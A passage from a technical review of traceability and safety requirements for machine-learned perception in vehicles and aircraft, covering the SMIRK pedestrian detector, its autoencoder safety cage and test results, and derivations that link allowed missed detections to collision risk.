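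| 4. Learning | Development log [U], trained model [V], internal test results [X] |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results [Z], verification log [AA] |
| 6. Deployment | Erroneous behaviour log [DD], operational scenarios [EE], system test results [FF] |

The other twelve artifacts are arguments. For each stage, AMLAS has a template that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and the team fills it in for its own system. The chain forms because one stage's output is another's input. The requirements in [H], for example, are inputs to the data, learning and verification stages, so a change to [H] can invalidate work in all three. Developers may also return to an earlier stage because of results from a later one.

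### From a missed pedestrian to a limit of 7%

The hazard analysis for SMIRK identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, called ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. During ghost braking, the driver has almost no chance of counteracting the sudden full braking.

The table follows the missed pedestrian through the chain.

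| Step | Artifact | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | [E] | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| System safety requirement | [A] | SYS-SAF-REQ1: brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Machine learning safety requirement | [H] | SYS-ML-REQ1: identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under 4 seconds |
| Performance requirement | [H] | SYS-PER-REQ2: a false negative rate of at most 7% within 50 metres |
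| Robustness requirement | [H] | SYS-ROB-REQ4: identify pedestrians whatever their appearance |
| Data requirement | [L] | DAT-COM-REQ2: include all types of pedestrian found in the ODD |
| Datasets | [N], [O], [P] | Development, internal test and verification images |
| Model tests | [X], [Z] | Misses within 50 metres: 0.31% internally, 3.2% in verification |
| System test | [FF] | Braking in 25 of 25 pedestrian scenarios, with two collisions |

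The four-second figure comes from the design of an earlier research system, and Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80 metres that several other requirements use.

The 7% limit in SYS-PER-REQ2 has a weaker basis. A companion requirement, SYS-PER-REQ1, specifies 93% accuracy within 80 metres, a figure taken from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team tested whether 93% was workable for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests. It took the idea for SYS-PER-REQ2 from earlier research on evaluating neural networks. No published calculation connects a 7% miss rate with the chance of hitting someone. SYS-PER-REQ2 has a backward link to SYS-ML-REQ1 and would therefore satisfy the tracing rule in ISO/PAS 8800, but the link explains only why a limit exists, not why it is 7%.

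### Eight figures in three datasets

The team connected requirements to data with a matrix of 12 machine learning requirements against 19 data requirements. A cross means that the data requirement at least partly addresses the machine learning requirement. SYS-PER-REQ2 has only one cross, at DAT-COM-REQ2, which requires the data to include all types of pedestrian.

"All types" here means the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker a man. For each figure, a script ran 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, angles and distances, or 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which should not trigger braking. The team then divided the images by figure:

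- The development data show a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes, with cylinders as the only other object.
- The internal test data show a woman in casual clothes, a man in business casual, spheres and cones.
- The verification data show a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

As with the series of German sign images, a random split would have put near-copies in both training and test data. Dividing the images by figure prevents this and makes the test harder, since the network has to recognise people it has never seen. However, the network then learned from only three of the eight types. The full collection satisfies DAT-COM-REQ2, but the development data does not, and readers would miss this difference if SYS-PER-REQ2 were linked simply to "the dataset".

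The negative examples are even more limited. Only about 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian. A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, whereas images from real roads would include animals, bins and signposts without anyone having to specify them. Borg and colleagues found that the network needed the cylinders to learn to tell people from simple shapes. They consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question.

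### The safety cage

The team expected the network to mistake unfamiliar objects for people, so they wrote SYS-ML-REQ2, which requires the component to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD).

The main part of the safety cage is an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained it only on the development data, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The measure is the mean squared difference between the original pixels $x_j$ and the rebuilt pixels $x'_j$:

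$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - x'_j)^2$$

If $E$ exceeds 0.004, the cage rejects the detection and the car does not brake. Simple rules also check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air.

The team tried several ways of choosing which pixels to check. With the whole image, the autoencoder could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed $E$ too little. They got the best results by cutting out the area around the detected object and stretching it to the average proportions of a pedestrian. Because each scenario contains only one object, they also adopted the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under which SMIRK permanently ignores an object after rejecting it once.

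### What the model tests measured

The developers ran the internal test. Engineers from another company, who had not helped build the model, ran the verification test on images the developers had never worked with. The results below are for the network alone and for the network with the autoencoder added.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal: alone | Internal: with cage | Verification: alone | Verification: with cage |
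|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-PER-REQ1: correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| SYS-PER-REQ2: misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| SYS-PER-REQ3: false positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| SYS-PER-REQ4: five-frame sequences with two or more misses | see below | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

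On its own, the network failed SYS-PER-REQ3 in both tests. The developers had set its confidence threshold to give 0.1% false positives on part of the development data, but it mistook the new shapes for pedestrians more often than that. With the cage, SMIRK rejected every shape. The few remaining false positives were real pedestrians, mostly distant children in the verification data, whose predicted boxes overlapped the true ones too little to count as correct. Borg and colleagues argue, reasonably, that braking for a badly outlined child is not ghost braking.

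The cage also rejected real pedestrians. In the verification data, it raised the number of images with misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The resulting rate of 3.2% is still within the limit, so the team counts SYS-PER-REQ2 as met.

SYS-PER-REQ4 is more doubtful. It requires the component to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences, so at most 1% of sequences can have more misses. The results tables use a limit of 3%. With the cage, the verification result is 2.3%, which is within the tables' limit but above the requirement's. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as satisfied and do not explain the difference. Either number may be a mistake, but the link from the requirement to its test result is broken until someone corrects one of them.

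### The construction worker

The team also broke the results down by type of pedestrian. It singled out children as the most troublesome group and showed that SMIRK meets the limits for them, missing them in 0.81% of images within 50 metres, but the published counts suggest a larger problem elsewhere.

The only adult man in the verification data is the construction worker, so the results for "males" describe only him. Adding the cage raised the misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the worker. All the extra misses in the verification data occurred within 50 metres. If the worker appears in about a third of the images at that range, SMIRK misses him in 8% to 9% of those images. This estimate is not in the paper, but it means SMIRK would fail SYS-PER-REQ2 if the 7% limit applied to each type of pedestrian separately. The worker's miss rate also seems to conflict with SYS-ROB-REQ4,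 which requires SMIRK to detect people whatever their appearance.

A likely root cause is that the autoencoder's training data included no construction workers, so it treats the worker's clothes as unfamiliar. This is only a hypothesis, but someone could test it with the public data by adding the worker to the development data, retraining the autoencoder and counting the rejections again, ideally with a different worker as the test figure.

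The policy on anomalies makes each wrong rejection more serious. Usually a later frame can make up for a missed one, but under this policy, if the cage rejects the worker in the first frame it checks, SMIRK does not brake for him at all.

### Braking in simulation

For the system tests, the team split six factors, such as walking speed and distance, into ranges. The ranges give 2,430 combinations, from which the team chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of values. Another 13 scenarios used the simple shapes. The team then repeated the scenarios, randomly changing every number by up to 10%.

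SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked for the pedestrian in all 25 basic scenarios as soon as the radar's time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the impact speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the second, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. Both count as passes because SYS-SAF-REQ1 requires only that the car start braking.

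The short distance only partly explains the second collision. A car braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have slowed to under 4 m/s before it reached her. The recorded delay is zero, but it covers only the time between the radar reporting the danger and SMIRK commanding braking, so it would not include a late radar report or a slow response from the simulated brakes. SYS-ML-REQ1 has the same limitation, since it applies only after the radar has reported.

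These tests could easily have missed the problem with the construction worker, who appears in four of the 25 scenarios. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass all eight runs with him, four of them randomised repeats, almost half the time.

### Two inspections and a log of errors

Two formal reviews produced the evidence that the requirements themselves were sound. Both were Fagan inspections, in which reviewers first read a document separately, each from an assigned perspective, and then meet to compare findings. The inspection of the requirements specification supplied the validation results [J], and the inspection of the data specification supplied the justification report [M]. The team used the overlap between the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how much work remained. The reviewers who had raised problems later checked the corrections, each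 of which can be traced to a change in the public code repository.

The first inspection led the team to add SYS-ROB-REQ4, on appearance, and SYS-ROB-REQ3, on a pedestrian's size in the image. The test plan links the separate results for men, women and children to DAT-COM-REQ2, which concerns only the data. The two added requirements mean that the component itself must also detect people of any size and appearance.

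Both inspections took place before the main tests, so they could not catch a test limit that differed from the requirement. Other errors also remained. The matrix has no column for DAT-BAL-REQ3, which requires both positive and negative examples. The test plan links partly visible pedestrians to DAT-COM-REQ4, which concerns viewing angles, instead of DAT-COM-REQ6, which concerns partial views. The team had inserted two new requirements above DAT-COM-REQ6, so the link probably kept the old number. Software can find a missing column, as a later section describes, but a link to the wrong requirement looks valid.

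Failures that the team did notice went into the erroneous behaviour log [DD]. It has three main entries:

- Detection is worse for pedestrians who are partly outside the camera's view. With the cage, SMIRK finds 78% of them in the verification data. This entry bears on DAT-COM-REQ6.
- Distant children cause most of the false positives, 507 out of 512 of them beyond the 80-metre limit. The team relates this to SYS-ROB-REQ3 and considers the requirement met within the ODD.
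- The autoencoder cannot reliably tell cylinders from people at close range. The team blames a shortage of close-up training images and switched the check off for objects within 10 metres.

The last entry comes closest to the causal chain that Burton describes, with a cause in the data, an insufficiency and a countermeasure. The team compared the autoencoder's errors over four distance ranges, which shows where it fails, but they would have needed to add close-up images and retrain it to show why. The log, as the paper presents it, has no entry for the construction worker.

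In the safety case, the log supports the claim that predictable errors will not violate the requirements once SMIRK is running. The argument relies on the cage to catch these errors and on the driver to take over. But the cage can only cancel braking. If the network misses a pedestrian, the cage has no detection to examine, so the argument relies on the driver alone for this hazard.

### Where a trace can end

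SYS-ML-REQ1 has no function in hand-written code to link to, and nobody can say which of the network's 7.5 million parameters implement it. Five years before SMIRK, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán raised this problem in a short contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017). They asked whether links have to reach particular parts of a network before a car can pass certification, and named three places where a link might end instead:

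- a safety cage around the network;
- a model of the network that people can interpret;
- the examples used to train and test the network.

They offered these as directions for research. SMIRK uses the cage and the examples but not an interpretable model, and Borg and colleagues state that its networks produce no explanations of their outputs.

The cage gives the trace for SYS-ML-REQ2 a definite end point, with a threshold anyone can read and a test that shows what happens without the cage. But its main part is an autoencoder, another neural network trained on the same three figures as the detector. As with the detector, nobody can link a decision, such as rejecting a cone, to particular weights. Only the hand-written rules give the trace an end point that an engineer can inspect line by line.

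The trace from SYS-PER-REQ2 runs through DAT-COM-REQ2 and the eight figures, and ends at the examples. Such a link shows what the network could have learned, but not whether it did. For the construction worker, the link leads only to images that the team used for testing.

An interpretable model would come closest to an ordinary trace, because an engineer could read how it reaches a decision. But the car would still run the original network, so someone would have to show that the two agree, especially on the unusual inputs where failures are most likely.

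### Linked examples and the general case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in a set of safety case templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. One of the "defeaters" they list, meaning reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case, is that engineers can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but not to the parts of the network that fulfil it. Engineers can therefore show that individual examples are covered, but not that the network meets the requirement in every case where it applies.

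Tests cannot cover every input to hand-written code or a neural network. Programmers can also reason from hand-written code itself, but the safety argument for a network has to depend almost entirely on examples.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose two main remedies. The first is to add test cases and simulations traced to the specific requirement, and to repeat tests after every change. They accept that more tests reduce the doubt but don't remove it. The second is to label groups of data by the hazardous cause they represent, without using those labels in training. SMIRK's breakdown by type of pedestrian is similar, and without it the worker's results would be hidden.

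Their other remedy is to write requirements that state more clearly what the system can and cannot detect. This may restrict how people can use the system, but it gives more assurance about the uses that remain. The SMIRK team could apply the 7% limit to each type of pedestrian. On the published counts, SMIRK would then fail to meet the limit for the construction worker, and the team would have to improve the autoencoder or take road workers out of the ODD. That restriction would be hard to keep to on a real country road, because the car would have to recognise a road worker to detect that it had left its ODD.

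## Deriving detection requirements from collisions: a car and an aircraft

Neither SMIRK's 7% limit nor the 95% in the BSI use case has a complete published derivation from the vehicle level. This derivation is hard because vehicle-level engineers count collisions per hour or per kilometre, while network developers count errors per image. Whether an error leads to a collision depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, the software that processes the detections, and whether the detector also gets the neighbouring images wrong. Researchers have published derivations that deal with all of this for a car approaching a stationary vehicle and for an aircraft taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign.

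### Missed frames on a dry and a wet road

A small example, with illustrative numbers, shows the basic reasoning. A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, which its detector can recognise from 100 metres away. The car can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs this distance to stop:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{25^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 52 \text{ m}$$

That leaves 48 metres, which the car covers in 1.9 seconds. At 10 frames per second, the detector can miss the first 19 frames and the car will still stop in time if it keeps braking after the first detection. If the detector also misses the 20th frame, the car has only 50 metres left and hits the vehicle at 5 m/s. Anyone can check this reason for the requirement "detect a stationary vehicle no later than the 20th frame after it comes within 100 metres".

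On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 m/s².

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Stopping distance | 52 m | 78 m |
| Distance to spare | 48 m | 22 m |
| Time to spare | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Missed frames the car can tolerate | 19 | 8 |

If the detector misses 19 frames on the wet road, the car hits the vehicle at about 14 m/s, even though the detector has met its requirement. The braking figure probably comes from a different team, so the requirement needs a backward link to it. Without that link, someone could add wet roads to the ODD and nobody would know that the number of missed frames allowed has to drop from 19 to 8. The engineers could instead keep the 19 frames and limit the car to 78 km/h in the wet. The example ignores delays in the software and the brakes. A half-second delay would use up five frames on either road.

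### Patterns of error and four kinds of condition

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to specify a dangerous run of missed detections. A missed detection in a single frame is usually harmless, because the car can brake slightly harder afterwards.

Their refined model, STEAM, therefore adds patterns over time. A hazardous behaviour pattern specifies how large and how long a deviation in the vehicle's behaviour must be to become dangerous in a given scenario, such as "braking interrupted for at least two seconds in total". A hazardous error pattern specifies the same for a component's errors, such as "at least 20 missed frames during the approach".

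STEAM also sorts the conditions in a scenario by whether they affect what the sensors receive and whether they affect the harm a given misbehaviour causes.

| | Affects the sensor input | Does not affect the sensor input |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the harm** | An obstacle in the lane | Road friction |
| **Does not affect the harm** | The obstacle's colour | Conditions that the analysis can ignore |

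This division saves work because engineers can assess how bad an interruption in braking would be using only the conditions that affect the harm, leaving out paint colours and fog. They add the conditions that affect the sensors when they estimate how often the interruption will happen. Triggering conditions are always in the left column, but not every condition there is a trigger, since an obstacle's colour may have nothing to do with a particular missed detection.

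The wet road is easy to overlook because its lower friction does not show up in the camera image, so no set of test images would reveal that the limit should be 8 frames. Rain also changes the image, so a requirement for wet roads needs links to both the lower friction and the change in the image.

### Working back from the collision

MoSAFE, the accompanying method, derives the patterns from a model of the vehicle and the road. In the main example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The plan is to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short of the vehicle. Braking this way takes 15 seconds, or 150 time steps of 0.1 seconds. In an emergency the car can brake at 8 m/s².

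Czarnecki and Kuwajima first show that this intended behaviour is safe. They then add interruptions, during which the car stops braking and accelerates at 1 m/s². The number, timing and length of the interruptions could vary endlessly. To avoid simulating them all, the researchers use a theorem that a single interruption can always replace several and lead to a harder impact. For example, two interruptions with a total of 4 seconds cause an impact at 6 m/s, but a single one of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same effect. The total length of the interruptions therefore determines the worst possible outcome:

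| Severity class | Impact speed | Total interruption that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 (lowest) | up to 5.3 m/s | from 1.97 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | from 2.29 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | from 2.76 s |
| S3 (highest) | above 10.3 m/s | from 3.57 s |

If the car fails to brake in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps, it cannot collide. This limit is stricter than necessary for most of the approach. By the model's equations, an interruption of 1.97 seconds causes a collision only if it begins when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres away. At the start of the approach, the car could fail to brake for almost 7 seconds and still stop in time. Weak braking does little harm in this model. If the car always brakes at half the calculated strength, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, because it keeps recalculating how hard it needs to brake.

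The next task is to find which detector errors would cause the interruptions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima borrow a concept from program verification, the weakest precondition, which is the broadest condition on a program's input that leads to a given outcome. Here the outcome is the interrupted braking, and the researchers look for every sequence of misses that would produce it. They work backward through the components:

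1. The braking controller does not brake in any step for which the tracker reports no vehicle. So 19 steps without braking correspond exactly to 19 steps without a tracked vehicle.
2. The tracker remembers a vehicle for a few frames after the detector loses it. It can hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any. The exact set of dangerous sequences is hard to write down, so the researchers use a larger set that is certain to contain it, namely all sequences with 19 or more misses.
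3. The detector is a neural network, and nobody can write down which images will make it miss a vehicle. The derivation stops here.

The resulting requirement limits the probability that the detector has 19 or more misses in 150 frames, and the acceptable crash rate determines that limit. Using the larger set in the second step is safe because a limit on the whole set also limits the dangerous part of it. But the set includes harmless sequences, such as isolated misses that the tracker bridges, so a detector could exceed the limit without being dangerous.

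Unlike the 95% for stop signs, this requirement excludes a detector that concentrates its misses in a few approaches.

### Comparing the model with running software

The calculation assumes that the car knows its speed and distance exactly and reacts without delay. To check how much this matters, Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied the method to WISE-ADS, a real automated-driving system running in a detailed simulator. They added its reaction times to the model and matched the other values to the simulated car. In this scenario, the car stops within 56 frames. The model predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe. If the system has already detected the vehicle, its tracker bridges another 9, for a total of 16.

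They then suppressed the detections for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the worst moment according to the model, and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17% of the runs with 24 and in all of them with 27. The model is more conservative than the simulation mainly because it assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can during the interruption, which the real software did not do.

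For the safety case, the researchers use the limit from the simulation and require a low probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames. This limit provides less assurance than the model's. Even after 100 runs without a crash, the crash probability could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. A cautious team could keep the model's limit of 16 or run more simulations with 23 missed frames. All 500 runs took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer, so 3,000 more would take about 45 hours and, if none crashed, would lower the upper bound from 3% to about 0.1%.

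### From missed frames to a crash rate

A limit on error patterns still needs to be connected to the crash rate of the whole vehicle. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) had already proposed such a connection. Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for the part of a safety case that links the system level to a perception component.

The argument in ISCaP is deductive, so if the claims at the bottom are true, the claim at the top follows mathematically. Only the bottom claims rest on generalising from tests, and these are the only places that need what Burton calls a leap of faith. The top claim limits the probability of a crash that the component's errors cause. The team divides this risk budget among hazardous situations and reserves a share for situations that it has overlooked. For each situation, three factors limit the risk:

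$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{error pattern} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{error pattern, situation})$$

The team then splits the middle factor by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or unusual vehicle colours, and measures the detector's errors under each.

A trace link in ISCaP therefore contains a formula as well as a type. When developers retrain the detector, they only have to remeasure the lowest-level figures and can then use the formulas to calculate the effect on the crash rate. The measurements also count only relevant errors. For a stopped car ahead, the test records whether the detector finds that car and ignores its other mistakes.

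Salay and colleagues demonstrate this with a lidar detector called PointPillars in a car with a top speed of 40 km/h. From physics and simulation, they conclude that a crash needs at least 14 missed frames out of 55. They calculate the probability of this from the miss rate per frame, $p$:

$$P(\text{14 or more misses}) \le \sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l} p^l (1-p)^{55-l}$$

They expected more misses in crowded scenes, with over 10 objects within 40 metres, so they tested these separately.

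| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, contrary to the assumption. But the test included only 67 crowded frames, so the confidence margin more than doubles the miss rate, and the formula turns this into a probability about 180 times that of other scenes. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk. If the team tested the same detector on as many crowded frames as other frames and measured the same 4.5%, the overall risk figure would fall to about a ninth of its current value.

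The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. That amounts to at most one crash in about 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres, since Salay and colleagues assume an approach every 500 metres. This upper limit comes from cautious assumptions, and they set no target for it. Still, a reader who saw only the per-frame probability could easily think the detector was good enough.

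### Error rates without causes

Crowding is an influencing factor under the tracing rule, but the measurements do not support the suspicion that it causes more misses. The calculation still works because it needs only the error rate in each kind of scene. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue more generally that identifying triggering conditions, as ISO 21448 expects teams to do, may be neither feasible nor necessary for showing that a system is safe.

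They give three reasons. A detector may miss an object because of the background, particular noise, or a general look of the scene that nobody can put into words. Proving a cause may require images that differ in only one respect, which may be impossible to make. Methods for explaining a network's decisions are not yet good enough for safety work. They propose instead that a team divide the operating conditions into groups, measure the rate of hazardous error patterns in each group, and weight each rate by how often those conditions occur. Lists of known triggering conditions can help the team choose the groups.

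This is a convincing way to decide whether a detector is good enough. It helps much less when the detector fails, because developers cannot tell from the rate whether to collect more data, change the network or add a sensor. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that knowing the cause can help correct an insufficiency and strengthen a safety case. The result also depends on the groups, as SMIRK's construction worker showed. A team that does not know what causes the misses may well choose groups that conceal them.

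### An aircraft and a "No Entry" sign

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for an aircraft emergency braking system adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead during taxiing, and a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs, which mark restricted areas. The system warns the crew if it confirms a sign. It can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilots remain the main protection, and the system helps if they are distracted.

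Pai starts from aviation regulatory guidance, which assigns an acceptable probability, called a quantitative safety objective, to each severity of failure. Carmakers lack this starting point. A missing or false warning counts as minor, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers then divide the objective among the system's parts using a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine into a system failure. The learned component receives 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because an aircraft passes two of these signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

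Fault trees normally assign probabilities only to hardware. For software, aviation engineers rely on a rigorous development process, since a program with an error fails every time it receives an input that triggers the error. A trained network is just as deterministic, but Pai argues that it still has a failure probability because the images it gets wrong occur with a certain frequency.

The component decides from 12 successive images. This number follows from a taxiing speed of up to 15.4 m/s, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 85 metres. Pai does not repeat the derivation, but it resembles the one for the car. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. It covers the remaining 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds, enough time for 12 images at 10 per second.

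Pai chooses to confirm a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the component fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. With a miss probability of $p$ per image, the requirement is:

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i} < 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

The left side reaches the objective at $p \approx 0.124$. Pai limits the network's generalisation error, its true error rate on images it has not seen, to this value and sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for the miss rate in tests. At 0.1, the component would fail on about 1 sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the objective allows.

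The gap between the two limits also determines the amount of test data. Pai allows half of it, 0.012, as the difference between the measured and the true error rate, and accepts a probability of 0.001 that the difference is larger. A general statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives the number of samples:

$$\eta \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2 \times 0.012^2} \approx 26{,}393$$

These samples must be independent. Twelve images of one sign taken during one approach are nearly identical, so the team would need closer to 26,393 separate approaches. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could justify a smaller number.

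The 2024 study used a less exact formula. It allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required 5 detections for confirmation. By Pai's formula, that component would fail on about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the objective. A backward link from the 19% to the safety objective would not have revealed this discrepancy.

One of Pai's own requirements also needs clarification. It sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each group of 12 images, which allows at most two misses. A network that misses exactly 10% of images at random would meet the other requirements but violate this one in about 11% of the groups, where it would miss three or more images.

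Pai also leaves out false alarms, and he acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Without false alarms, the calculation gives no reason to wait for 6 detections. If a single detection were enough, the network could miss 49% of the images and still meet the objective, but any false detection would trigger a warning.

### When misses come in runs

The formulas for the lidar detector and the runway sign both assume that misses are independent, which is no more realistic than it was for the stop-sign detector's false alarms. If the aircraft's network misses every tenth sign in all 12 images of that sign and detects the other signs in every image, its miss rate is the permitted 0.1, but the component fails on 10% of signs, 500 times the objective.

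Pai recognises that the images are not independent. He argues that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that the team must verify them all on realistic, correlated images. Since one of these requirements is the objective itself, the faulty network would not pass. This is a fair defence of the procedure as a whole, but it greatly reduces the value of the limit per image. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the component fails on fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, the team would need about 15,000 approaches without a failure. The limit of 0.1 is a useful target for developers, but meeting it does not show that the aircraft is safe.

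Salay and colleagues limit their assumption to typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car in one frame, they expect it to miss the car in all the following frames too, and they want a separate formula for such cars. If the detector never recognises one car in a thousand, the probability of 14 or more misses is at least 10⁻³, which is ten times the figure they calculated for all scenes together.

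Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method avoids the assumption if testers count error patterns in whole recorded approaches instead of calculating them from single frames. This requires more data, because each approach, with its 56 or 150 frames, counts as a single observation.

### The objection from BMW's safety framework

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which is the step these derivations attempt. But ISO 26262 is hard to apply to components that sometimes fail without being faulty, and ISO 21448 suggests breaking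 down the risk for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it.

The problem is less serious in cars with an attentive driver, who can correct most mistakes. Makers can then accept, say, one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and test for that rate on the road. At Level 3 the driver cannot step in quickly, so the detectors must meet much stricter limits.

An example from the framework, with invented numbers, shows how strict. A vehicle that has stopped between two lanes partly blocks the car's path. This happens once in 50 hours, a car that does not react will always crash, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the maker allows one death in a billion hours from this scenario, the car may fail to react with this probability:

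$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Showing this directly would take about two million successful encounters. Werling and colleagues therefore use a camera, a radar and a lidar, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. In another example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating this directly would take about 100,000 encounters. They assume independence only for a first analysis, and the framework includes a separate step for dependent failures.

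MoSAFE and ISCaP answer part of the objection by converting a limit on the vehicle's behaviour into a limit on detection errors, with steps that an outsider can check. Pai does the same for the aircraft. Czarnecki and Kuwajima assign ISO/PAS 8800 the task that begins after this conversion. However, the car methods take the acceptable crash rate as given, and a team still has to decide how to divide it among scenarios. Werling and colleagues get their rate from accident statistics, by requiring the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers do.

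Strict limits also make the assumption of independence more dangerous. Suppose the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ applied to the pattern of 24 misses in 56 frames. If misses were independent, a detector could miss almost 15% of frames and still comply. But if the detector never recognises one type of vehicle, and that type accounts for one approach in a million, that type alone would produce the pattern with twice the permitted probability, and no realistic test of single frames would reveal the problem.

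The worked cases also have only one detector each, whereas the BMW example suggests that a Level 3 car needs several. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that if safety depends on redundancy, their safety case template would have to model simultaneous failures explicitly, and that error patterns across several sensors would help with this. They have not worked out such a case.

The derivation also needs components that exchange information people can interpret, such as the distance to a vehicle. If a car's software is mainly neural networks, its components may exchange only numbers with no clear meaning. Engineers can still calculate how long the car can be allowed to fail to brake, but they cannot turn the result into a requirement on any one component.

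## Testing a requirement under named influencing factors: a lidar detector and a battery estimator

A limit on missed frames applies throughout the ODD, but a team can measure errors only in the places and weather it has recorded. A detector that meets the limit on dry roads may exceed it in rain, so the team needs separate evidence that the detector meets the limit in rain.

An overall average can hide the difference. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a camera-based detector on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and counted how many of the people in the images it found.

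| Conditions | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

Herd and colleagues report 25% for the last row because their statistical method adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each group. They conclude that engineers should either test more in fog at dawn and dusk or restrict the detector's use in those conditions.

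If the observations are independent, 22 people are enough to conclude that the detector would fail a requirement to find half of the people in these conditions, since a standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%. But if it had found all 22, its true rate could still be as low as 85%. Showing that a component meets a strict requirement therefore takes many observations, even though a few can show that it fails one. The 22 observations may also not be independent, since people in the same image share its fog and light.

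### A lidar detector that rejects uncertain boxes

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examine what happens when engineers choose a setting under one condition and use it under another. Their detector detects cars in lidar data by combining four PointPillars networks, the type Salay and colleagues used. The four networks differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The detector draws a box if at least three of them detect a car.

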